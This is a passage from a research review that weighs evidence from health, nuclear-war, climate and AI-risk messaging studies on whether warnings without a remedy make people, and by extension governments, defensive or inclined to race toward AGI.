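| Bigsby and Albarracín | The same, in messages that cast doubt on the remedy | Intention and behaviour | 0.23 (17) |
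| Bigsby and Albarracín | Frightening messages with efficacy information against frightening messages without it | Intention and behaviour | 0.79 (19) |

The two largest meta-analyses agree closely, but they are not independent. Dolores Albarracín worked on both, and the later one reused just over half of the earlier samples and added only 15 new comparisons. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if two separate teams had done their own literature searches.

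### Whether a warning needs a remedy

All four meta-analyses support adding a remedy, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. In Bigsby and Albarracín's main analysis, information that the remedy works raises the effect of fear from 0.18 to 0.35, a gain of 0.17. When they directly compared frightening messages with and without this information, the gain was 0.79. Some of the messages in the direct comparison told people that the remedy was useless or difficult, which widens the gap. In the main analysis, the less frightening messages could also mention the remedy, which would hide part of its benefit. The direct comparison is more relevant to someone who has already decided to issue a warning, although it covers only 2,166 people.

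Whether a warning needs a remedy depends partly on the outcome measured. The two large meta-analyses indicate that frightening messages have a small positive effect on attitudes and intentions even without one. The six studies that Peters and colleagues accepted suggest that a remedy is necessary to change behaviour. Both findings could be true, since people often fail to do what they intend. *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?*, a meta-analysis of attempts to make people feel more at risk, reports the largest effects when a programme raised perceived risk, response efficacy and self-efficacy together. Even then, the effect was 0.98 on intentions and only 0.45 on behaviour.

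Research on particular hazards shows a similar gap between how people respond to a warning and what they then do. According to *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of 13 studies, threatening road-safety messages frightened people a good deal but had no reliable effect on how they drove. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles and finds generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one measured behaviour, and in that study adding a fear appeal to a flipchart made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccine. If governments resemble these audiences, a minister's expression of concern after a briefing is poor evidence of what the government will do.

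Very few of these experiments tested a warning with no remedy. Bigsby and Albarracín counted response efficacy as absent when a message did not connect the recommended action with a good result. A leaflet that told people to stop smoking, without adding that stopping prevents cancer, would be counted as lacking it. Its readers would still know what to do, and most would assume that it works. Officials who hear that AGI could kill everyone, and who know of no treaty that a rival would keep, would know much less about what to do or whether it would work.

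Messages that disparage the remedy, such as telling people that they could catch HIV even while using a condom, come closer to that situation. On average, these messages still moved people toward the advice, with an effect of 0.23, although they should have done worse than no warning if hopelessness makes people give up. Bigsby and Albarracín treat the result with caution because it rests on 17 comparisons and because researchers may have written the frightening messages more persuasively. A condom that sometimes fails is also still worth using, so the finding is more relevant to warnings that a treaty might not stop every violation than to warnings that nothing can be done.

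Researchers also disagree about which kind of efficacy matters. *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a review of six meta-analyses, concludes that self-efficacy is especially important. Bigsby and Albarracín found that messages had about the same effect with information about self-efficacy (0.29) as without it (0.31). But two thirds of the messages they studied contained no such information, and only one article, Wurtele and Maddux's, varied the two kinds of efficacy separately.

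Telling people that they are capable may also fail to convince them. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* (Engelbrecht, van der Laan and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which students went through an interactive story about heavy drinking and some could control how it turned out. Among the 123 students analyzed, those with greater self-efficacy had stronger intentions to limit their drinking, but controlling the story did not raise self-efficacy. Similarly, officials could read a detailed proposal for verifying a treaty and still doubt that their own government could carry it out.

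### The dispute over backfiring

In 2018 Gerjo Kok and colleagues published *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, whose subtitle calls faith in fear appeals a "false belief". According to Moussaoui and colleagues' summary of the dispute, critics hold that fear appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. Campaigners still use them because it seems intuitive that scaring people should work. The article drew seven published replies. Ron Borland argued that fear appeals can work, and Brewer, Hall and Noar pointed to evidence that pictures on cigarette packets increase quitting.

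Kok, Peters and Ruiter accept that a threat can change behaviour when people have an effective remedy that they can use, and Tannenbaum and colleagues accept that a remedy improves the result. They disagree about what a warning does without a remedy and what it should be compared with. A warning can work better than no message but worse than a different one. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies, with 21,656 participants, in which messages about the benefits of preventing disease were more persuasive than messages about the losses from failing to prevent it. That would be a reason to tell governments what they could gain from a treaty, but it does not show that warnings make matters worse.

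Tannenbaum and colleagues merged attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one score, but they gave separate results in an appendix. *Appeal to fear in health care* criticises the merging and says, incorrectly, that they did not report behaviour separately. For messages that stressed only the severity of a danger, the interval for behaviour ran from −0.08 to 0.42, so these messages may have had no effect on what people did. AI warnings that dwell on extinction without saying how likely it is would fall into this group.

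Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that there are no known circumstances in which fear appeals backfire, though some individual results in their tables are negative. One of the larger negative effects comes from an AIDS study that Witte and Morrison published in 1995, in which the frightening message did worse than its comparison (*d* = −0.32) even though it included a remedy. With 122 participants, the interval around that figure runs from roughly −0.68 to 0.04, so the result could be due to chance. A collection of 248 samples will contain some negative results even if no message does harm.

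A review of HIV programmes offers better evidence of harm. Earl and Albarracín (2007), in *Nature, Decay, and Spiraling of the Effects of Fear-Inducing Arguments*, compared changes in 150 programme groups with changes in 34 control groups. Fear-inducing arguments made people feel more at risk but reduced their knowledge of HIV and their use of condoms. Counselling and an HIV test, which gave people a way to resolve their fear, increased both, as the theory of fear control would predict. But the groups came from different programmes, which may have differed in much besides fear. In Bigsby and Albarracín's collection of experiments, 33 comparisons on HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases had an average effect of 0.32 in the intended direction. No condition has yet reliably made behaviour worse in both programmes and experiments.

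A warning can work on average but have no effect on some people or put them off. After a New Zealand campaign against drink-driving, the rate of fatal crashes fell among young women and middle-aged men but not among young men, the campaign's main target, according to a study described in *Appeal to fear in health care*. A warning about AGI could likewise make most governments more cautious but fail with the two or three that matter most.

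Defensive reactions are also a poor guide to what people do later. Moussaoui and colleagues cite a study in four countries in which smokers who reacted more strongly against warning labels were slightly more likely to try to quit, the opposite of what the EPPM would predict. A minister who calls a warning about AGI alarmist may therefore still order an inquiry into it.

Messages about death might work differently from other warnings, as terror management theory proposes. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions from the theory on 248 samples, 89 of which received messages that mentioned death, and none held up. For example, the theory predicts that these messages become more effective after a delay, once people stop pushing the thought of death away, but they did not. This counts against Hunt and Shehryar's experiment, which favoured the theory. The test is crude, though, because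 it considers only whether a message mentioned death, and a passing mention on a leaflet about sunbathing is very different from a warning of human extinction.

Judging by the health evidence, a person who hears a warning without a remedy will probably intend to do slightly more about the danger than someone who hears nothing, but clearly less than someone who also hears of a remedy that works. This supports the first step of the claim only in a weak form, since low efficacy goes with more defensiveness, but the defensiveness does not usually outweigh the benefit of the warning.

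### Applying the results to governments

The fear in these experiments was mild. Only 71 of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection measured it. In those, the frightening messages raised it by a full standard deviation, which is a large change on a questionnaire but is little evidence of terror. The participants were mostly young, and in Bigsby and Albarracín's collection about half the samples consisted of people aged 18 to 22. They read a leaflet or watched a film, and often answered questions the same day. A cabinet that believed its country might not survive the decade would be under far greater strain, and might respond in ways that researchers could not ethically provoke in an experiment.

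People could also carry out these remedies without anyone else's agreement, by brushing their teeth, wearing a condom or booking an injection. In Bigsby and Albarracín's collection, messages about the environment and society had an average effect of 0.06, the smallest of any topic, while messages about cancer had an effect of 0.55, possibly because an individual can do little about pollution. Research on nuclear war and climate change examines this difficulty directly.

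Fear appeals work better when they recommend something that people need to do only once, according to Tannenbaum and colleagues. A government signs a treaty once, but to comply it must refrain, year after year, from building a profitable technology. On this evidence, a warning is more likely to persuade a government to sign a treaty than to comply with it.

These experiments would also miss a reaction like racing, because researchers measure how far people move towards the recommended action. A smoker who responds to a frightening leaflet by switching to a brand he believes is safer has taken the danger seriously and chosen his own remedy, but on a scale of intentions to quit he gets the same score as a smoker who ignored the leaflet. Similarly, a state that responded to a warning about AGI by trying to build a safer version first would get the same score on a scale of support for a treaty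 as a state that ignored the warning. To detect racing, an experiment would have to offer it as a possible answer.

These experiments involve no rival, so they cannot test collective efficacy. A smoker who quits gets the full benefit to his lungs even if his neighbour keeps smoking.

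## Studies of warnings about nuclear war and climate change

An American who feared nuclear war in the early 1980s could not make herself safe by changing her habits. The remedy, if there was one, was an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, and she could only support it by voting, marching, giving money or writing to her senator. Climate change is similar, because one household's emissions make no noticeable difference to the weather it will live through. Both dangers resemble AGI more than smoking does, because nobody can remove them alone and people who contribute to the remedy share its benefits with people who don't.

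A citizen who hopes for such an agreement has to believe that people like her can influence their government, a belief psychologists call political efficacy, and that the rival government would comply. Most of the studies measure political efficacy. A cabinet deciding what to do about AGI already controls its own policy and mainly needs to know whether its rival would comply, so research on citizens applies to it only indirectly.

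The research is also thin. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, found 256 articles published between 1987 and January 2024. Only 57 used samples that represented the general population, and only 10 used a validated scale to measure what people did. Just four studies had plans that the researchers registered before collecting data. Much of the best evidence comes from the last decade of the Cold War.

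### What the public believed, felt and did

The psychologist Susan Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies, mainly surveys of American adults. People described nuclear war in abstract terms, mentioning ruin and barren land more often than burned or bleeding people. By 1983 about 70 per cent rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor, up from about 40 per cent in the 1950s. The average respondent put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetime at one in three in a Pittsburgh survey and one in two in a Chicago survey.

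Someone who thinks there is a one-in-three chance of nuclear war, and does not expect to survive it, believes they have roughly a one-in-three chance of being killed. Fiske compares this to a cancer diagnosis with the same odds, which would badly upset most people. But while people mentioned fear and sadness when interviewers asked about nuclear war, they seldom thought about it otherwise.

Their views on policy were much clearer. In one study, 77 per cent supported a mutual freeze, in which both superpowers would stop adding to their nuclear arsenals, and support varied little with age, sex, income or education. Most people did not support a unilateral freeze. They wanted restraint only if the other side showed it too, and a government would probably set the same condition for a treaty on AGI.

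Hardly any of them did anything to bring about a freeze. Most people did not write to their representatives, join or fund an organisation, or sign a petition. Fiske points out that most people pay little attention to politics, and that there was no evidence that they expected their actions to make a difference. She argues that if their actions would have made no difference, their calm was not irrational. Someone who doesn't write to their senator because they expect a form letter in reply is not necessarily avoiding their fear, so inaction alone is poor evidence of a defensive response.

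In November 1983 American television broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about the aftermath of a nuclear war. It came close to being a mass warning without a remedy, since it dealt neither with policy nor with whether political action could help. Dozens of researchers studied its effects, and Fiske reports that they differed by type of response:

- **Beliefs:** Viewers became more pessimistic about shelters, food, medical care and their own survival.
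- **Feelings:** Some people reported more worry, and both viewers and non-viewers reported more hopelessness. People also thought about nuclear war more often, but this faded after several weeks.
- **Policy preferences:** Researchers found no change in attitudes to arms control or defence spending.
- **Action:** The White House, Congress and the newspapers received no flood of letters or calls. Some people telephoned antinuclear groups, mainly to ask for information.

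If frightening people without offering a remedy makes them want more weapons, support for defence spending should have risen after the film. Support for a mutual freeze was already too high to rise much, but it could have fallen a lot. The film is still only one event, and Fiske notes that the media rarely change political attitudes on any subject.

Americans seem to have thought about nuclear war even less after the Cold War. Lytle and Karl surveyed more than 1,500 people for *Understanding Americans' Perceptions of Nuclear Weapons Risk and Subsequent Behavior* and found that most did not think about the risk at all.

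### Activists, survivalists and deterrentists

A small minority did act. Antinuclear activists wrote to Congress and gave money to campaigns, while survivalists built shelters, stored food and water, and planned how to evacuate their families. In 1983 Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw studied what both groups believed. The table combines their findings with others that Fiske reviewed.

| | Can people prevent nuclear war? | Would they survive it? | How much do they worry? | What do they do? |
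|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average citizen** | Not by anything an ordinary person can do | Probably not | Little | Almost nothing |
| **Antinuclear activist** | Yes, if citizens work together | No | More than average in several studies | Political action |
| **Survivalist** | No | Yes | Little | Private preparations |

Of all private citizens, survivalists most resemble a state practising self-help. They see no joint way to prevent the danger, so they prepare to survive it alone. Their preparations may calm them, or they may have been calm to begin with. Survivalists also felt that they had little control over their lives in general, which might be expected to discourage them from preparing. Thompson (1992), in *The Prospect of Nuclear War*, cites a similar finding that people who thought outside forces governed their lives had more faith in civil defence.

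Tyler and McGraw's results are correlations, so they cannot show that doubts about prevention turned anyone into a survivalist. Someone who has spent his savings on a shelter has a motive to believe that it will work. Most Americans also doubted that nuclear war could be prevented, but unlike survivalists, they did not believe they would live through it. If doubt alone were enough to make people prepare on their own, survivalists would have been common.

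Another team, led by S. B. Hamilton, sorted people by their general outlook on nuclear war. Deterrentists believed a strong arsenal would prevent war by making it unwinnable, while disarmists looked to disarmament instead. Romanticists trusted human goodness to prevent war, hedonists thought war was so likely that they should enjoy themselves now, and altruistic fatalists thought nobody could prevent it and that they should do good in the meantime.

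Deterrentists come closer than survivalists to supporting a race, because their remedy is for their own country to stay well armed. They could still favour a mutual freeze if they wanted a strong arsenal only until the other side agreed to stop. Deterrence also differs from a race to AGI because it depends on neither side being able to win, while a country racing to AGI hopes to build it first. Hamilton's group found that disarmists thought and worried about nuclear war the most, while deterrentists reported only some worry. This counts against the idea that fear by itself makes people favour arms, although distrust of deterrence may also make people worry more.

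People whose job was to prepare for nuclear war were not noticeably more alarmed than civilians. In 1990 Thompson found that 9.1 per cent of 33 Canadian soldiers raised nuclear war as a concern without prompting, compared with 18.5 per cent of 65 students. The samples were small, so the gap could be due to chance. In his 1991 follow-up, military personnel felt less able than students to influence "the system", perhaps because they were used to following orders.

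### Whether efficacy leads to action

In 1986 Sharon Wolf, Larry Gregory and Walter Stephan used protection motivation theory, Rogers's account of how people weigh a threat and a remedy, to predict who would act against nuclear war. According to Fiske, people intended to do more if they thought war was both terrible and likely, and also if they felt politically capable and believed that political action works. The same beliefs matter in health research, although no individual can remove the danger of nuclear war.

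The pattern also holds for environmental problems. *Determinants and Distinguishing Variables of Pro-Disarmament Behavior and Responsible Environmental Behavior* (Nemiroff and McKenzie-Mohr, 1992) surveyed 140 adults about the arms race and another 140 about the environment. On both issues, activists differed from other people in how threatened they felt and how effective they thought activists' tactics were. They also differed in knowledge, sense of moral responsibility and social influences.

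Surveys like these cannot show whether people became confident before or after they became active. A woman who joins a peace group because her sister belongs to it may become more confident as she makes friends there and sees a local campaign succeed. Experiments avoid this problem, but few researchers have used them to measure political action on nuclear war.

McClenney and Neiss (1989) gave people material about nuclear arms control that was frightening, purely informative, or designed to raise their sense of efficacy. Men who received the frightening material were less likely to act than men who received either of the other kinds, while women who received it were more likely to act. McClenney and Neiss attribute the difference to the way men learn to respond to fear, which they call the "macho" response.

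The result for men is some of the best evidence that a warning can backfire when the remedy is political. However, it comes from one experiment, and the result for women was the opposite, so it would be rash to apply it to cabinets, even though they are mostly male in many countries. It also concerns activism on arms control, so it does not show whether the frightened men wanted more weapons or just did nothing. People who showed less denial were more likely to act. *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a dissertation on the same research, adds that denial and a sense of power over political events both directly affected people's intentions.

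People who feel unable to reduce a danger may also fear it less. *The possibility of nuclear war*, a dissertation based on a survey of Americans, found that people who believed citizens could reduce the risk tended to report more distress about it. People may allow themselves to worry about a danger only when they think they can do something about it. Fuld and Nevin (1988) suggest another reason in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War*. When no action seems to change the outcome, people can stop telling real threats from false ones because they gain nothing from knowing the difference.

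In Witte's extended parallel process model (EPPM), people judge the threat before the remedy. But if the lack of a remedy also makes people pay less attention to the threat, a government that sees no possible treaty might never study AGI closely enough to be frightened by it. That would be a reason to expect governments to drift rather than race.

### The argument from psychic numbing

Some antinuclear campaigners thought the public was too frightened to act. Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist who had studied survivors of Hiroshima, used the term "psychic numbing" for the way people shut off their feelings about nuclear weapons. Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti used the idea in *Scared stiff* (1986), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, to criticise the movement's best-known speech, which campaigners called a "bombing run". In it, Helen Caldicott, a paediatrician, described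 to audiences what a nuclear warhead would do if it exploded where they were sitting.

Sandman and Valenti argue that apathy cannot explain Americans' inaction on nuclear war, because Americans know the threat is dire. Since Americans also report little fear, Sandman and Valenti conclude that people must be suppressing their fear, which uses up the energy they would need to act. On this view, frightening speeches would make them more numb. Sandman and Valenti call this last claim "our wager" and acknowledge that almost nobody had studied very frightened audiences. They recommend appealing to anger, love and hope instead of fear, and giving people something easy and effective to do.

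Their own sources give this wager little support. Both research reviews they cite found that more frightening messages were more persuasive. Sandman and Valenti reply that the experiments covered dangers people cared little about and did not frighten them much. In one review, the correlation between the fear in a message and the fear in its audience was only 0.36, so differences between messages accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in the audience's fear. This objection is fair, and it applies to the later health experiments too, but it leaves the effect of terror unknown. The nearest evidence they found was that mild messages worked at least as well as strong ones on anxious audiences. Extra fear may therefore be useless for people who are already anxious, but this does not show that it numbs them.

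Tyler and McGraw's survey, which Sandman and Valenti cite in favour of hope, fits poorly with the rest of their argument. Activists worried about nuclear war more than the general public did. If fear were numbing, the most worried people should have been the least active. Sandman and Valenti could reply, as they suggest, that activists escape numbness because activism keeps fear bearable. But then hope and a sense of efficacy would explain who acts, and there would be no need to assume that everyone else is hiding terror.

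The weakest step is inferring that people suppress their fear because they report little of it, which treats calm people as evidence for the theory. Fiske warns that researchers who worry about nuclear war can easily assume that everyone else is worried underneath. After the film *The Day After*, people were far less likely to say that they put the threat of nuclear war out of their minds, the opposite of what the wager predicts. But Sandman and Valenti considered the film milder than expected, so it did not test the effects of terror.

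Hopelessness has better support than numbness as an explanation of inaction, and researchers can distinguish it from fear. Powell's master's thesis describes a 1986 analysis in which Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman used surveys of American high-school seniors to separate nuclear concern (worrying often about war) from nuclear despair (expecting annihilation). They found that the two had different patterns of answers. Sandman and Valenti's account of the nuclear freeze campaign fits this distinction. They write that the campaign attracted millions of new activists in 1982 because it offered credible hope, but that by 1985 many no longer believed in it, and some of those gave up.

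### Climate messages

The most widely reported evidence that dire climate warnings backfire comes from two small experiments. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) proposed that such warnings threaten people's belief that the world is just, orderly and stable, and that people protect this belief by doubting climate change. In the first experiment, some people read a doomsday message and others a positive one about technology that could reduce carbon emissions. According to Resilience's *Dire messages about global warming can backfire, new study shows*, readers of the doomsday message became more sceptical, especially if they believed strongly in a just world. Readers of the positive message were more open to believing in global warming and more confident that science could solve it.

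The second experiment had 45 participants, recruited online. To strengthen or weaken their belief in a just world, the researchers had half unscramble sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail" and the other half unscramble sentences with the opposite meaning, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*. Participants then answered questions about climate change. Feinberg and Willer report that both experiments supported their explanation. With about 22 people in each group, however, a difference would have to be about 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the second experiment could detect only a fairly large effect.

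If these results hold, they support the first step of the claim, because people who read about a disaster without a solution defended themselves by denying it. They support the last step much less, because denying a danger is not a reason to race. The messages also differed in more than whether they offered a remedy. A message about promising technology is more cheerful, and it offers hope that engineers will solve the problem rather than that governments will cooperate.

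*Climate Catastrophe*, a thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, tested the effects of fear and efficacy separately. Participants read a more or less frightening message about climate change, with or without specific information about effective action. The level of fear made no overall difference to their intentions. Information about effective action made them more willing to act collectively, such as by joining protests or signing petitions, but did not significantly increase their intentions to act individually, such as by saving energy at home. This may be because most people already know how to save energy at home, but fewer are convinced that petitions achieve anything.

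This is useful evidence for collective efficacy because the information worked where people depended on each other. The thesis concludes that its results support the EPPM, but this overstates the support, since the level of fear had no effect. Both versions of the message were frightening to some degree, so the experiment did not compare a warning with no warning. It also measured intentions rather than actions, and signing a petition requires much less trust than relying on a rival state.

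The largest climate experiment suggests that the effect of a bleak message depends heavily on what researchers measure. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and her colleagues published a test of 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries, the kind of large international study that Kause and colleagues want for nuclear weapons. One intervention was a "doom and gloom" message about the effects of climate change. The researchers measured four outcomes:

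- **Belief in climate change** rose most, by 2.3 per cent, when the intervention made climate change feel closer to home.
- **Support for climate policies** rose most, by 2.6 per cent, when people wrote a letter to a member of a future generation.
- **Willingness to share climate information** rose most, by 12.1 per cent, after the gloom message.
- **Costly action** did not rise after any intervention. Participants could do a tedious task on a screen to have real trees planted, and several interventions, including the gloom message, reduced the amount they did.

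The gloom message therefore spread well but did not get people to put in effort. Despair may be one reason, but people may also have had less patience for a dull task after spending several minutes on an intervention. The effects on the other outcomes were small and mostly limited to people who were not sceptical about climate change. If millions of people shared a video warning about AGI, that would be weak evidence that anyone would make sacrifices to reduce the danger.

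### Why people who saw no remedy rarely protected themselves

Across these studies, people who doubted that they could reduce a danger did nothing far more often than they protected themselves. In the 1980s most Americans doubted that they could prevent a nuclear war, and most did nothing, while only a small fraction built shelters. Private preparations were expensive, and few people believed they would work. The average American had no faith in either collective prevention or private preparation, and under the EPPM such a person would probably not try to reduce the danger.

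A country with no AI industry is in a similar position, but a government that thinks it could build AGI first and control it is closer to the survivalist or the deterrentist. The nuclear studies therefore suggest that a warning without a joint remedy would leave most governments passive, but they provide much less evidence about the few that could race. Citizens can also be passive while their state races. The people who did nothing about nuclear weapons in the 1980s lived under governments that kept building them.

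Some recent experiments do give people the option of using force. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes survey experiments on whether nearly 3,000 Americans would support nuclear strikes. People who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as projected American troop deaths rose. Psychic numbing, which in this kind of research usually means insensitivity to large numbers of deaths, also increased support for strikes. Lifton used the term to mean a flight from fear.

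The change among opponents suggests that ordinary people can come to favour a dangerous national remedy when a researcher offers one and their own side is at risk. But deciding to strike during a war differs from deciding to build up arms after a warning. To test the claim about racing, researchers would have to offer people both a build-up and a mutual freeze, and vary how likely the rival seemed to honour it.

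## Experiments and surveys on AI danger

Experiments on AI test the second step of the claim, that people who see no workable remedy for AI danger react defensively. Most measure whether a warning makes people more worried about AI or more willing to regulate it. Only a few measure anything like support for racing, so there is much more evidence on whether people believe a warning than on whether it makes them want their own country to build AGI first.

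### What warnings do to opinion

The experiment closest to the theory of fear appeals comes from a master's dissertation. Johanna, a student at Oxford, randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read an article about AI risk. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if someone misused them or if they escaped control. One article covered only the risks, to provoke fear. Another was more hopeful and described promising efforts to reduce the risks. The third moved from fear to hope.

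The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale of the risk of extinction from AI, 9 per cent of those who read the fear article chose the highest rating, compared with 2 per cent of the control group, and the share who chose the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. Readers found the fear article less credible than the others, which limited its effect. Discounting a frightening message is one of the defensive responses in Witte's extended parallel process model (EPPM), but readers may also have noticed that the article gave only one side.

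The participants then considered two remedies. The first was a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support for the agency above the control group's level. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between articles were not statistically significant. Readers of the hopeful article had more faith that regulation would work, which helped explain their support. Fear was also associated with support for regulation. That fits the version of the theory in which the effects of threat and efficacy add together, so a warning without a remedy still does some good.

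The second remedy was a six-month pause in certain AI development. The fear article had the strongest effect on support for it. Frightened readers favored a pause more and hopeful readers favored it less, perhaps because good news about other solutions made a pause seem unnecessary. Optimism about one remedy can therefore reduce support for another. The EPPM does not predict this difficulty for campaigners who want governments to halt AI development.

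On average, the warning article that covered only the risks did not backfire. But the questionnaire included the remedies that the article left out, so anyone who read the question about a federal agency learned of something the government could do. The United States could adopt either remedy on its own, and neither question covered what would happen if China carried on.

Johanna asks readers to treat her results with caution. It was her first study of this kind and she had one summer to do it. She says she tested too many things without robust hypotheses and had trouble choosing her statistical methods. A commenter on her summary added that, with only one article for each emotion, some other difference between the articles could explain the results. The role of perceived efficacy is also uncertain, because she measured it but did not vary it separately. People who like regulation for other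 reasons may be more likely to say it works.

In larger experiments, too, people did not simply reject warnings of catastrophe. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes three online experiments that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others saw headlines about its present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more than catastrophe throughout. Hoes and Gilardi were testing whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, not whether it makes them defensive. Still, if most readers had dismissed the danger to protect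 themselves, their fear of it should not have grown.

Another American experiment, from May 2024, used mock news articles of about 400 words. Compared with people who read only a short definition of AI, those who read about its harms to jobs, health care, education and privacy became less supportive of developing it and slightly more supportive of federal regulation, by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. Wanting less AI development is close to the opposite of wanting to race, although the question did not mention a rival. The same readers lost some confidence in science's ability to solve problems, which might make them doubt a technical remedy.

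That experiment could hardly have detected avoidance, because the researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. This is a sensible way to make sure that people read the text, but someone who finds a warning unbearable is likely to leave the page quickly.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) studied a much longer warning, an evening at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after the event.

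Both surveys asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and the mean from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose more partly because people chose from seven broad ranges. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

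The study had no control group, and one of its authors was the speaker whose persuasiveness it measured. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some may have felt pressure to agree with it afterwards. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and they would include anyone the talk upset or annoyed enough to make them leave. The surveys also did not ask what governments should do, so they would have missed an attendee who left believing that America must build superintelligence first.

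Experts seem harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) gave each of 111 AI experts one of four readings, ranging from a mainstream news story that did not mention AGI to *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid near-term scenario. None changed the experts' beliefs significantly, though the groups were small and only 87 experts continued past the reading.

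Field's survey is more informative about who wants to hurry. He asked experts when we should build AGI and how much they agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a five-point scale of agreement, those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 and those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. Experts who wanted it sooner also tended to think that people overstate the risk of catastrophe. In this sample, wanting AGI sooner was therefore associated with confidence rather than fear. One respondent did seem to want to race, complaining that the United States was restricting AI while enemy nations overtook it. But Field's question about timing did not mention countries, and an expert who wants AGI soon might be happy for anyone to build it.

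### Whether people avoid warnings of extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a 2025 paper that says people react badly to warnings of extinction, includes new data. In October 2025, Trippenbach and his colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last. Even 18- to 24-year-olds, who rated existential risk higher than most groups did, ranked it fourth of the six themes.

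These rankings give a campaign seeking petition signatures good reason to talk about jobs, but they do not show why existential risk did badly. Trippenbach and his colleagues attribute it partly to people's avoidance of reminders of death, an explanation they took from older research on other subjects and did not test. Their own results fit it poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also concern mass death, yet they did better. AI's dangers to children was among the most effective themes, even though focus group participants discussing it repeatedly brought up teenagers who had died by suicide.

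People may instead find extinction unlikely, or doubt that a petition could prevent it. A message about extinction could also persuade people and still rank below one about their jobs. Everyone in the test saw at least one message, so the test cannot show whether any of them put people off. In Johanna's experiment, readers of the fear article were slightly more likely than the control group to say that they would look for more information and talk to others about the risks. If they had been trying to avoid the subject, they would have been less likely to say this.

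Trippenbach and his colleagues also point out that AI ranks low when people list important problems, even though about 60 per cent say in various polls they are concerned about losing control of it. This resembles American opinion on nuclear war in the early 1980s, when most people accepted the danger but seldom thought about it. The inattention may be a defence against fear, but most people also pay little attention to problems that do not affect their daily lives.

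### A choice between racing and cooperating

The most direct test of racing comes from the Governance of AI Program, then a research group at Oxford, which published it in 2019 as part of a survey of American opinion. As *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes, every respondent first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. The United States and China, the text explained, were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda, and command and control. A control group read nothing more. The others read one of three short news articles:

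- **A nationalist message** argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- **A war-risk message** warned that the arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- **A common-humanity message** gave the same warning about war, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people instead of destroying civilisation.

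Everyone then considered two policies. In the first, the United States would invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. In the second, it would work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some of its advantages. The second statement gave examples, such as joint work between American and Chinese laboratories, or safety standards that both countries would create and commit to.

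On average, Americans weakly agreed with both more military investment and cooperation. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so a person's view of military investment barely predicted their view of cooperation. Of those who favoured cooperation, 29 per cent also favoured more military investment.

The war-risk message reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent. People who read it agreed significantly more with cooperation than with investment, while the other groups agreed with both about equally. None of the other messages, including the official's appeal to stay ahead of China, clearly changed either answer.

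People who read about a catastrophic war wanted less military AI than people who did not. This counts against the claim, which predicts that frightened people will want their own side to be better armed. Reading the message changed people's views on racing more clearly than their views on cooperation, so they did not simply switch from one policy to the other.

But the experiment did not include a group that saw no remedy. Whichever article they read, all respondents saw a statement in the questionnaire explaining how the two countries could cooperate. They also had some faith in such cooperation. Elsewhere in the survey, respondents put the chance that the United States and China could cooperate at an average of 48 per cent for aligning AI with human values and 40 per cent for preventing AI surveillance that violates privacy and civil liberties.

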